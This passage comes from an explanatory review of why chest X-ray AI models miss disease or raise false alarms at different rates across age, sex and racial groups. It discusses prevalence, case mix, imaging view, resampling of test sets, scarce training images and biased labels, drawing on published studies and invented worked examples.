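|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–44 | 303 | 18% | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| Age 45–54 | 310 | 23% | 46% | 14% | 49% |
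| Age 55–64 | 622 | 41% | 68% | 26% | 65% |
| Age 65–74 | 924 | 58% | 76% | 40% | 72% |
| Age 75–84 | 850 | 63% | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| Over 85 | 264 | 63% | 65% | 51% | 68% |
| Women | 1,690 | 43% | 65% | 28% | 64% |
| Men | 1,583 | 57% | 74% | 29% | 77% |
| White | 2,054 | 60% | 75% | 33% | 77% |
| Asian | 616 | 31% | 43% | 19% | 51% |
| Hispanic | 172 | 26% | 68% | 36% | 40% |
| Black | 107 | 48% | 82% | 18% | 81% |

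The model missed 70% of obstruction cases in adults under 45 and 24% in those aged 65 to 74. It missed 57% in Asian patients and 25% in White patients. In both comparisons, the group with more missed cases also had significantly fewer false alarms. Nashnoush and colleagues describe the model as more conservative in these groups and note that the disease was less common in them.

The difference in errors between age groups seems to come almost entirely from a shift in scores. By the bell-curve formulas, the error rates imply an AUROC of about 0.73 in the youngest group and 0.75 at ages 65 to 74, with the younger patients' scores about 1.2 standard deviations lower. A model that had fully learned the prior would have lowered them by 1.9. For Asian patients, the implied AUROC is 0.69, against 0.78 for White patients, so poorer ranking probably contributed to the difference in errors. The team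 compared the ethnic groups without adjusting for age, so age differences may account for some of the gap.

Not every group fits the pattern. Hispanic patients had the lowest prevalence of the ethnic groups, but the model's sensitivity for them was close to its sensitivity for White patients. That estimate is uncertain because only 45 of their examinations showed obstruction, and the figures for Black patients are just as uncertain. The disease was as common in patients over 85 as in those aged 75 to 84, but the model produced more false positives and more false negatives in the older group.

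This result can also arise without a learned prior. Obstruction is defined as a value below 0.70 on a continuous measurement, and in a group where few people fall below 0.70, those who do are likely to be only just below it. The model's estimates were off by 0.08 on average, so it will often classify a patient with a true value of 0.66 as healthy, but seldom one with 0.45. Healthy people in such a group tend to be well above the cut-off, so the model is less likely to classify them as obstructed by mistake. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore both fall with prevalence, even if the model cannot identify which group a patient belongs to.

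Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and it occurs in ordinary diagnostic tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and accuracy. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. In the Ontario data, it fell by about 0.5 points per point of prevalence between Asian and White patients, and by 0.8 between the youngest group and those aged 65 to 74. The fall in sensitivity is less typical. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which sensitivity followed no particular pattern.

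### Whether such a gap is unfair

In the exchange over the 2021 study, Bernhardt and colleagues treated such gaps as expected and correctable. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* goes further and calls equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness. When groups differ in health, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will usually have different error rates between them, no matter how much representative data its developers collect.

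The same paper simulated the effect of letting a model use the patient's group. Where group membership added information that the other data lacked, predictions generally improved for every group, as did net benefit, a measure that weighs disease found against false alarms. But a gain in sensitivity often came with a loss in specificity, or the reverse, so anyone who looked only at sensitivity could conclude that a better model had become less fair.

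Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, by contrast, want equal underdiagnosis rates regardless of prevalence. In the effusion example, the model misses 27% of effusions in Black patients and 17% in White patients. Effusions are rarer among Black patients, but that does not make a missed effusion less harmful to the patient who has one.

However, to make sensitivity equal at 83%, the hospital would have to flag Black patients from a risk of 14% and White patients from a risk of 25%. A Black patient with a 20% risk would then get a second look, but a White patient with the same risk would not. If finding 17 more effusions justifies 73 more false alarms, it is hard to see why it would do so in only one group. That is a reason to lower the threshold for everyone. With a 14% threshold for all patients, sensitivity would be 83% for Black patients and 91% for White patients. The model would miss less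 disease in both groups, but a gap in sensitivity would remain.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see serious flaws in using a separate threshold for each group. There is too little data from small groups to set one accurately, and the boundaries of racial categories are unclear. Equalising underdiagnosis alone is easy if the patient's group is known, but it can create a large gap between groups in overdiagnosis.

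Good calibration alone does not show that a model is useful or fair. A model that gives every patient the average risk of their group is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones within that group. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a score that passes a statistical test can still do harm, depending on how people use it.

Whether a model should use a difference in prevalence depends largely on why the prevalence differs. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of a dataset in which race is correlated with disease because of unequal access to healthcare. If sick patients from one group are less likely to reach the hospital, the dataset understates how common the disease is in that group, and a model that learns this base rate will miss too many cases there. If the group is younger and healthier, the lower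 base rate is accurate. The images and labels can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to assume a cause and decide whether the model should be allowed to use the base rate. The argument against equal performance as a test of fairness also depends on the assumption that the records are unbiased and represent the patients the model will serve.

A base rate learned at one hospital may also be wrong at another. Effusion was recorded in 16% of Black patients' images in Boston and 33% at Stanford. A model that used the Boston rate at Stanford would underestimate these patients' risk, and the extra effusions it missed would result from that error rather than from accurate predictions.

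## Differences in age, illness and how images are taken

A model can miss a disease more often in one group than in another even if the disease is equally common in both. Patients in one group may be younger or less ill, they may have other illnesses, or staff may have taken their X-rays at the bedside instead of in the X-ray room. Each of these differences changes how the image looks, which affects how easy the disease is to find.

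### Mild and severe cases

In an invented example, group A is older and more seriously ill than group B. In both groups, a model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. Among patients without the disease in either group, it raises a false alarm for 40% of those with another heart or lung condition and 10% of those who are otherwise well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 200 |
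| – severe cases | 150 | 50 |
| – mild cases | 50 | 150 |
| – cases the model finds | 135 + 25 = 160 | 45 + 75 = 120 |
| Patients without the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| – with another condition | 500 | 100 |
| – otherwise well | 500 | 900 |
| – false alarms | 200 + 50 = 250 | 40 + 90 = 130 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 13% |

The model is equally likely to detect a mild case in either group, but it misses 40% of all cases in group B and 20% in group A because most of group B's cases are mild. It also raises fewer false alarms in group B, where fewer healthy patients have a condition that resembles the disease. The bell-curve formulas convert these rates to AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.84, so a different mix of patients can look almost exactly like a shift in scores. A learned base rate does not explain the difference, since prevalence is the same in both groups.

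*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* calls this presentation shift, meaning that the disease is equally common in two groups but looks different in their images. A better model might find 70% of mild cases instead of 50%, which would raise sensitivity to 85% in group A and 75% in group B. That would halve the gap between the groups, but the gap would close only if the model found mild cases as often as severe ones.

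Mild illness raises the false positive rate for the "no finding" label. A patient with a faint abnormality looks nearly healthy, so the model is more likely to assign the label by mistake. This may partly explain why young patients have such high underdiagnosis rates.

The mix of diseases also affects error rates, and it differs between racial groups in the real data. Among the images showing disease in Glocker and colleagues' Boston test set, 38% of White patients' images and 26% of Black patients' images showed a pleural effusion. The 2021 underdiagnosis study found that models are relatively unlikely to label patients with an effusion as healthy. Suppose a model wrongly labels as healthy 8% of patients with an effusion and 26% of patients with other diseases, regardless of race. Its underdiagnosis rate would be 19% for White patients and 21% for Black patients. The measured rates were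 19% and 25%, so with these invented error rates, the mix of diseases would explain about a third of the gap.

Patient groups that differ in age usually differ in illness too. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, a study of X-rays from the US veterans' health service, every disease label except lung lesion and pneumothorax (air around the lung) became more common with age. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks images with a disease above images without it, was fairly stable across age groups, so older patients are not always harder to rank.

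Errors also differ by age in other kinds of image. Lotfinia and colleagues found a median difference in false positive rate between age groups of 32 percentage points for skin cancer models and 42 for glaucoma models. Differences by skin type or race were not significant in either. Case mix could plausibly explain the age differences, but both diseases also become more common with age, so the models may have learned to predict them more often in older patients.

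### Bedside and standing films

For a routine chest X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. Patients who are too ill to stand are X-rayed in bed, often with a portable machine. The beam then enters through the front, giving an anteroposterior (AP) view. The heart looks larger in this view because it is further from the detector, and many of these patients can't take a full breath. According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR are portable AP films.

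A bedside X-ray is therefore a sign of a sick patient, whatever the lungs look like, and so are the breathing tubes, chest drains and ventilator equipment that often appear on it. Rafferty and Rajan warn that models may learn to associate such devices with particular diagnoses. For example, chest drains treat pneumothorax, so a model that relies on drains to detect it will miss patients who haven't had a drain inserted yet. If patients in one group are more often X-rayed before treatment, the model will miss more disease in that group. Detectors, exposure settings and image processing can mislead a model in similar ways, but most public datasets don't document them, so researchers can usually check only the view.

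Racial groups differ somewhat in how often they have each view. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that AP views make up 76% of the frontal images of White patients, 72% for Asian patients, 69% for Black patients and 66% for Hispanic patients. The effect on error rates depends on how differently a model treats the two views. Suppose a model wrongly clears 15% of sick patients on AP views and 40% on PA views. If sick patients have the views in these proportions, the underdiagnosis rate would be 21.0% for White patients and 22.8% for Black patients. Even with such a large difference between views, the racial gap would be less than 2 points, because the two groups differ by only 7 points in their share of AP views.

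Using a separate threshold for each view can remove this part of the gap. If developers set each threshold so that the model wrongly clears 20% of sick patients on that view, it will wrongly clear 20% of sick patients in both groups, however many bedside films each group has. To choose the threshold, the hospital needs to know the view but not the patient's race.

Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race*, reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis by choosing thresholds separately for each view. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's paper as evidence that the view contributes heavily to a model's ability to detect race, so they left side views out of their own experiments.

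*RadDiff* (2026), which presents software that describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, summarises Lotter's explanation that the way images are taken makes patients of some races look less abnormal. It reports a similar pattern in a model trained on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, which underdiagnosed Asian patients more often than White patients. Training on equal numbers evidently didn't prevent this. Asian patients aren't always underdiagnosed more often, however. In Boston, Glocker and colleagues measured underdiagnosis rates of 17% for Asian patients and 19% for White patients.

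Lotfinia and colleagues made four comparisons. The strictest, mentioned earlier, was between patients from the same hospital and age band whose images were taken from the same view. The table shows in how many of the 117 models the racial difference in false positive rate remained significant.

| Patients compared within the same | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 |
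| Hospital and view | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 |

The falling counts may exaggerate the role of view and age, because splitting the patients into smaller sets makes any difference harder to detect. The group with the fewest false alarms differed by age. In Boston, it was the Hispanic group in most models for each age band under 80, and the Black group for patients aged 80 or older.

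### Resampling the test patients

Glocker and colleagues examined how much of the gap comes from the choice of test patients. They first tested their Stanford and Boston models on other patients from the same hospital, using thresholds that gave a 20% false positive rate across all patients. The Stanford test set had 38,240 images of White, Asian and Black patients, and the Boston set had 55,262. More than three-quarters of the images in each set were of White patients. Black patients were on average seven years younger than White patients in the Stanford set and five years younger in the Boston set.

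They then built a second test set by drawing images from the first, with repeats allowed, so that the three racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. An image of an older Black patient might appear several times, while one of a younger Black patient might not appear at all. The model was unchanged, so any change in the gap came from the new mix of patients.

Each cell of the table gives the rate before and after resampling.

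| Label | Hospital | FPR, White | FPR, Black | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | Stanford | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% | 79% → 80% | 84% → 81% |
| No finding | Boston | 19% → 20% | 25% → 21% | 75% → 74% | 80% → 77% |
| Pleural effusion | Stanford | 21% → 21% | 16% → 18% | 77% → 78% | 71% → 72% |
| Pleural effusion | Boston | 22% → 22% | 15% → 16% | 84% → 85% | 79% → 80% |

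After resampling, the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients for "no finding" disappeared at Stanford and shrank from 6 points to 1 in Boston. For effusion, the gap in false positive rate shrank from 5 points to 3 at Stanford and from 7 to 6 in Boston. The gap in sensitivity, which is measured only in patients who have an effusion, stayed at 6 points at Stanford and 5 in Boston. Sutariya and Petersen cite this study as showing that racial disparities tend to disappear after such adjustments, which is a fair summary of the results for "no finding" but not for effusion.

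Equalising prevalence can't have closed the "no finding" gap by itself. The underdiagnosis rate depends only on the sick patients, and drawing more healthy images and fewer sick ones doesn't change the mix among them. The improvement must have come from a different mix of sick patients.

Age probably doesn't explain all of the 5-point drop in the Boston gap. Yang and colleagues found an underdiagnosis rate about 20 points higher in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. These groups are roughly 55 years apart, so a five-year difference would account for about 2 points. This is a crude estimate from a different model, and it assumes that the rate changes steadily with age. The mix of diseases could explain some of the rest of the drop, if the resampling also made effusions equally common among the sick patients of each group.

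The remaining gap for effusion has several possible explanations. The model may have learned a lower base rate for Black patients, which it would still apply to a resampled test set. Black patients' effusions may also be smaller on average. The team couldn't match patients on size because the label is the same for a thin line of fluid and for fluid that fills half the chest. The imaging view could also contribute, since the team didn't balance it.

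The simplest model built on Google's features had a wider racial gap in effusion sensitivity than the DenseNet-121 (11 points against 6) on the same kind of resampled Stanford test set. The mix of patients was the same for both, so something about the models must matter too. Case mix could still contribute, however. The model built on Google's features was less accurate overall, and in the invented example, the model that found fewer mild cases had the wider gap. If Black patients' effusions are harder to see, a weaker model would miss a disproportionate number of them.

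Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of adapting the foundation model Rad-DINO to detect eight diseases in MIMIC-CXR. They balanced the test set demographically while preserving how common each disease was, and compared performance by race, sex and view. Gaps remained in this study too, which fits the idea that case mix is only part of the cause. The method with the best overall performance didn't consistently have smaller gaps, so a more accurate model won't necessarily perform more evenly across groups.

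### Swapping the training data

When Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other hospital's patients, as described earlier, the models were less accurate, but their underdiagnosis rates (false positive rates for "no finding") stayed the same for White and Black patients. In Boston, the AUROC for White patients was 0.82 with the Stanford-trained model and 0.85 with the Boston-trained one. The Stanford-trained model correctly labelled 69% of healthy White patients and 75% of healthy Black patients as "no finding", compared with 75% and 80% for the Boston-trained model. Both models had underdiagnosis rates of 21% for women and 19% for men.

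The gap in effusion sensitivity differed little between the two models. In Boston, it was 5 points with the Boston-trained model and 7 with the Stanford-trained one. At Stanford, it was 6 points with the Stanford-trained model and 5 with the Boston-trained one.

Case mix could explain this stability, but so could faulty labels in the test set, because the patients and their labels stayed the same whichever model the team tested.

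### What resampling cannot separate or correct

Glocker and colleagues balanced race, age and prevalence together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Matching one factor at a time would help, but each factor's measured contribution would then depend on the order of matching. Suppose matching age alone shrinks a 6-point gap by 3 points, matching the mix of diseases alone shrinks it by 4, and matching both shrinks it by 5. Age contributes 3 points if researchers match it first but only 1 if they match it second.

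*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles this with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. In the example, age would get 2 points and the mix of diseases 3. The method reweights images to estimate how performance would change if, for example, the annotation protocol differed but the scanner did not. It finds the weights by training networks to recognise each kind of difference, and these networks can overfit on small medical datasets. The paper applies the method to segmentation, the tracing of structures in an image, so its value for explaining gaps in disease detection between patient groups is still an open question.

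Resampling also can't correct wrong labels, as Glocker and colleagues point out, because the resampled test set contains the same mistakes.

Resampling also does not add information about a small group. The Stanford test set has 312 "no finding" images from Black patients. The 95% confidence interval for the share that the model correctly cleared was 80% to 88% before resampling and 80% to 82% afterwards. The second interval is narrower because the resampled set repeats the same images many times, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

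Balancing a test set on some characteristics can make it less balanced on others. At Stanford, the model correctly cleared 79% of healthy women and 79% of healthy men in the original test set, but 78% and 82% after resampling. The team had matched age and disease between racial groups, not between women and men. Part of a gap between the sexes on such a test set may therefore come from the balancing.

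### When the adjustment hides unequal care

Adjusting for differences between patient groups can hide a gap in model errors that ought to worry people. Suppose patients in one group have poor access to a family doctor, so they fall seriously ill at a younger age or reach the hospital only as emergencies. Their age, the severity of their illness and the share of their X-rays taken at the bedside then partly result from unequal care. Matching the groups on these factors would remove some of the effects of unequal care from the comparison, and the model might look harmless.

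*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* accepts the premise of this objection. It attributes differences in health between racial and ethnic groups partly to social and structural conditions, and it warns that even an accurate model can make disparities worse. It recommends using adjusted comparisons alongside unadjusted ones.

That seems right, because the two comparisons are useful for different decisions. In the invented example, matching on severity would make the sensitivities equal, showing that the model detects equally severe disease equally well in both groups. It would still miss 80 of the 200 sick patients in group B and 40 of the 200 in group A. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know that, whatever the cause. The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding how to reduce the errors. Here, the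 developer should work on detecting mild disease and would gain little from looking for a fault specific to group B.

Adjusting for differences in illness also depends on medical records, which unequal care may have distorted. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* notes racial disparities in screening for and diagnosing chronic lung diseases, which suggest the recorded prevalence by race is inaccurate. If so, researchers who match groups on recorded lung disease would be using the wrong rates.

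Patients who never reach the hospital are harder to account for. If the chance of entering a dataset depends on both illness and group, even a model that predicts accurately for the recorded patients may misjudge risk in the wider population. Researchers can give some recorded patients more weight, but this doesn't supply data on the missing ones, so they have to make an assumption about who those patients are.

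## Too few training images from some groups

The most common explanation for uneven errors is that developers trained the model on too few images from some groups. The groups in the public datasets do differ in size. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analysed CheXpert images, of which 78% came from White patients, 15% from Asian patients and 7% from Black patients. The smallest groups shrink further when patients are also divided by sex. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) lists 66,760 training images from MIMIC-CXR, of which 25,141 show White men and 1,221 show Asian women.

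Training adjusts a network's settings to reduce its average error over all the training images. Asian women have only 2% of the weight in that average, so settings that work badly for them raise it very little. If the disease or the surrounding anatomy looks different in the small group, the network will be worse at telling that group's sick patients from its healthy ones. Having few training images should therefore lower the group's AUROC, not just shift its scores.

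Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the effect of group size. In simplified notation,

error in a group = a / (images from the group)^p + b / (all images)^q + c

The first term shrinks as developers add images from the group itself, and the second shrinks as they add images from any group. The last term, c, is the error that remains however many images they collect. The table shows the error for group A and for two versions of group B in an invented example where a is 3, b is 4, and both exponents are 0.5.

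| Training images | Group A, floor 10% | Group B, floor 10% | Group B, floor 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 from A, 4,000 from B | 13.6% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| 20,000 from each | 14.1% | 14.1% | 17.1% |
| 200,000 from each | 11.3% | 11.3% | 14.3% |

Training on equal numbers of images from each group closes the gap in error rates if both groups have the same floor, meaning the error rate that remains however many images are added. If group B has a higher floor, because its disease is harder to see or its test labels are less reliable, equal numbers only halve the gap, and ten times as many images don't narrow it further.

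Experiments provide good evidence that having too few training images from a group can cause a gap in performance between groups, but they don't establish that scarcity causes the gaps researchers have measured, or that more images would close them.

### Training on one sex

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases in NIH ChestX-ray14 and set the share of training images from women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Men and women supplied the same number of images of each disease, which rules out a difference in prevalence. The team repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of 48,568 images each and measured the AUROC separately in men and women. They used mainly a DenseNet-121 and confirmed the results with ResNet and Inception-v3, and on the CheXpert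 dataset.

Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC in women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied only 25% of the images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with balanced training. But for each sex, AUROC did not differ significantly between balanced training and training on that sex alone, even though balanced training replaced half of that sex's images with images of the other.

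This is strong evidence that scarcity can lower the AUROC. The team changed the training images and compared results within the same sex, so a difference in illness between men and women can't explain why the result for women changes with the training mix. The experiment is weaker evidence about models trained on the full datasets, because women supply 44% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert's, shares closer to half than to a quarter.

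### Training on healthy X-rays only

*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer et al., 2024) reports a similar experiment on anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector learns only from healthy X-rays and gives higher scores to images that resemble them less. If few of the training images come from women, a healthy woman's X-ray may get a high score and cause a false alarm.

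The team varied the share of each sex, age group or race from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of training images constant. They trained 1,560 models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH data, leaving out images with tubes or other support devices. Half of the images in each test set showed disease. To compare groups, they introduced the subgroup AUROC, the probability that a random sick patient from the whole test set scores higher than a random healthy patient from one group. Like the cross-group AUROC of Kallus and Zhou, this measure changes when a group's scores shift.

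The AUROC within a patient group rose almost in a straight line with that group's share of the training images. Raising the share from 0% to 100% increased AUROC by about 0.09 for women, 0.05 for men, 0.07 for patients up to age 31 and 0.04 for those over 60. The results at 0% and 100% alone predicted the values in between with an average error of about 0.006. The effect was less regular for racial groups, especially White patients.

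On the NIH data, however, the ordinary AUROC within each group did not improve as that group's share of the training images grew, and adding men or older patients left it the same or worse for every group. Scarcity had mainly raised the scores the detectors gave a group. So the prediction that scarcity lowers a group's AUROC fits Larrazabal's classifiers, which learned from both sick and healthy patients, but not these detectors. When a model has learned only from healthy patients, an equal AUROC across groups is weaker evidence against scarcity as the cause of their different errors.

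Training on equal shares of each group did not equalise performance by sex or age either. After balanced training, the subgroup AUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women on the NIH data, and 0.73 for young patients and 0.63 for old ones on MIMIC-CXR. The gap between men and women was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data in CheXpert, 80% in MIMIC-CXR and 100% in the NIH data. Race was the only attribute for which balanced training left no significant difference. Meissen and colleagues suspect that some groups are harder for these models to learn, though they also mention labelling errors as a possible cause.

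### Women's anatomy and chest drains

Anatomy might make some groups harder to diagnose. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that the shadow of the breast can hide an abnormality in the lower lung or be mistaken for one, and that this affects radiologists too. If breast shadows were the main cause, women would be at a disadvantage in every dataset, no matter how many images of women it included.

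In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this on the NIH and CheXpert datasets. They used one X-ray per patient, so that people with dozens of images would not dominate, and chose one showing disease where possible. They trained ResNet-50 networks on sets of images in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

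For some diseases, one sex had the higher AUROC whatever the mix of men and women in the training images. In the NIH data, the networks detected pneumothorax better in men even when every training image came from a woman, but in CheXpert they detected it better in women. Anatomy can't easily explain a gap that reverses between hospitals. When the team cropped off the lower two-fifths of each image, which removes the breasts, accuracy fell slightly for both sexes but the gap remained.

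When Weng and colleagues tested the pneumothorax networks on the other hospital's patients, they found large gaps only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the networks were trained on. Glocker and colleagues swapped models between Boston and Stanford, and the racial gaps in underdiagnosis also stayed largely the same. In both cases, the gaps seem to come at least partly from the test images, which adding training images doesn't change.

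Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, identified chest drains, the usual treatment for pneumothorax, as a likely cause of the performance gap between men and women. Their networks gave higher scores to X-rays with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The drain had become a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain, which makes the men's cases easier to detect. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain, so more men would receive misleadingly high scores. These differences match the direction of the gap in each dataset.

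In CheXpert test patients, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women when drains occurred at their natural rates, but not when drains were made equally common in both sexes. The result is persuasive, though it rests on 972 images whose drain labels came partly from non-experts, and a small test set can miss a remaining gap. Collecting more X-rays of women would probably not have removed the main cause of the original gap.

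### When the larger group does worse

*FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that produce text about chest X-rays, found that the largest patient group often did not have the best results. On MIMIC-CXR, results were almost always best for Black patients, who supply less than half as many images as White patients. On PadChest, patients over 65 never had the best results, although they are by far the largest age group. If scarcity were the main cause of the measured gaps, the largest group would usually have the best results.

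Brain scans provide another exception. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans, varying the share of scans from women from 0% to 100%. They also tested whether the networks could identify which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years. In this second test, a higher share of women in the training data improved accuracy for both sexes. The researchers suggest that women may receive a diagnosis at an earlier stage of the brain disease, which would make their scans more useful training examples. A simpler model, which used only age and three brain volumes, was more accurate than the networks, and the share of women had no significant effect on its accuracy. The training sets were small, with 379 scans each, including those used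 for validation.

Other studies find worse results in smaller groups. Rafferty and Rajan report that models perform worse on chest X-rays from under-represented age and sex groups. This comparison can't show that scarcity is the cause, because a small age group may also differ in its illnesses or in how staff take the X-rays. Mottez and colleagues found the widest gaps by race, where the group sizes are also very unequal. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, and found an average gap of 8.7 points by race, 4.1 by age and 1.6 by sex. But this measure rises with prevalence, and an enlarged heart was recorded in 18% of Black patients' images and 12% of White patients'. Some of the gap could therefore appear even if the model ranked patients equally well in every group.

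Ordinary AUROCs give little evidence that a shortage of training images causes racial differences in model performance. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial difference in AUROC within either hospital, though their test could have missed moderate ones. Training the encoders on race-balanced data also barely changed the gaps in false positive rate.

### When a group's share matters

Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear effect of the training mix, while other teams have found almost none. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why. They trained a network on a random sample, then retrained its final layer on 11 mixes of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images the same. They did this for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR and skin lesions in HAM10000, and compared many ways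 of dividing the patients into groups.

The effect of a group's share of the training images ranged from none to substantial. The effusion model was just as accurate for older patients when the retraining images included none of them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the team left that source out of training. Neither a group's rarity in the original sample nor poor initial performance predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

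A better predictor was how different the two groups' features were. Alloula and colleagues compared the features of patients with the same diagnosis, using a distance that is 0 if the groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If this distance is at most ε, they proved that changing the mix for the final layer can change a group's accuracy by no more than

2ε + the change in overall accuracy

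If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most 4.5 points. If effusions produce nearly the same features in men and women, a man's X-ray is almost as useful as a woman's for training the final layer to detect effusions in women.

The features differed more by imaging view or procedure than by sex or race. When the team adapted two radiology foundation models, balancing the images by sex or race had little effect, but balancing them by view or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 percentage points. The effects were larger when the team trained whole networks from scratch, which may help explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, who also adjusted the whole network, found a clearer result.

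Most of these experiments kept the training set the same size, so every image added from one group replaced an image from another. A hospital that collects new images can also keep the old ones, and the formula of Rolf and colleagues then predicts a benefit from both the group's own images and the larger total. When Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned dermatology models on more varied photographs, the AUROC gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but those photographs also included diseases that were new to the models.

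### Choosing which images to collect

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for deciding which group's images to collect. For chest X-rays, it starts with a pilot sample of 512 images from Black patients and 512 from White patients. An existing network turns the images into features, which a second network learns to compress and reconstruct. AEquity estimates how many images each group needs for a given disease from how quickly the second network's error falls as the sample grows. It recommends collecting more images from the group that is harder to learn if combining the groups raises the estimate, and equal numbers from both if it doesn't.

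The team then built training sets of up to 30,000 images for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a more accurate vision transformer. Each cell lists the AUROC for White patients first, then for Black patients.

| Network and training images | Pneumothorax | Atelectasis (collapsed lung) | Consolidation | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary mix | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.64 |
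| ResNet-50, AEquity | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Transformer, ordinary mix | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Transformer, equal numbers | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Transformer, AEquity | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

With the ResNet-50, AEquity reduced the racial gap by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The gap narrowed for atelectasis because results improved for Black patients, but for pneumonia it narrowed because results got worse for White patients. For consolidation, the model became less accurate for both groups.

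The transformer's results are less encouraging. Its gap for pneumothorax was about 0.07 with all three training sets, and its gap for consolidation was about 0.05. For atelectasis, it had almost no gap even with the ordinary mix, so using a better network worked as well as choosing the images did for the ResNet-50. The remaining gaps are uncertain. The team repeated the training 50 times but always tested on the same patients, so the published confidence intervals don't account for chance differences between patients.

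Where new images are too expensive, developers can give the existing images of a small group more weight in training. Rolf and colleagues found that this can help when a group is badly under-represented, but less than a training set with a better mix of groups would. Extra weight also makes the result depend heavily on the few patients in that group whose images the developers already have.

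## Labels that are wrong more often for some groups

More images from a small group help only if their labels are right. Random labelling mistakes do limited harm because they largely average out in training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models were robust to random errors but sensitive to even modest systematic ones. Annotation shift is systematic, so a model can learn to reproduce the mistake.

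### How a label is made

Labels in the public chest X-ray datasets can go wrong at two steps. The doctor who reads the image may miss the disease, or see it and leave it out of the report as unimportant. The software that extracts labels from the report may then misread what the doctor wrote.

Either step can go wrong more often for some patients. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A poorly funded clinic may have a scanner that makes lesions hard to see, a hospital that mainly serves one community may have less experienced radiologists, and doctors may be slower to diagnose patients of a particular sex or race.

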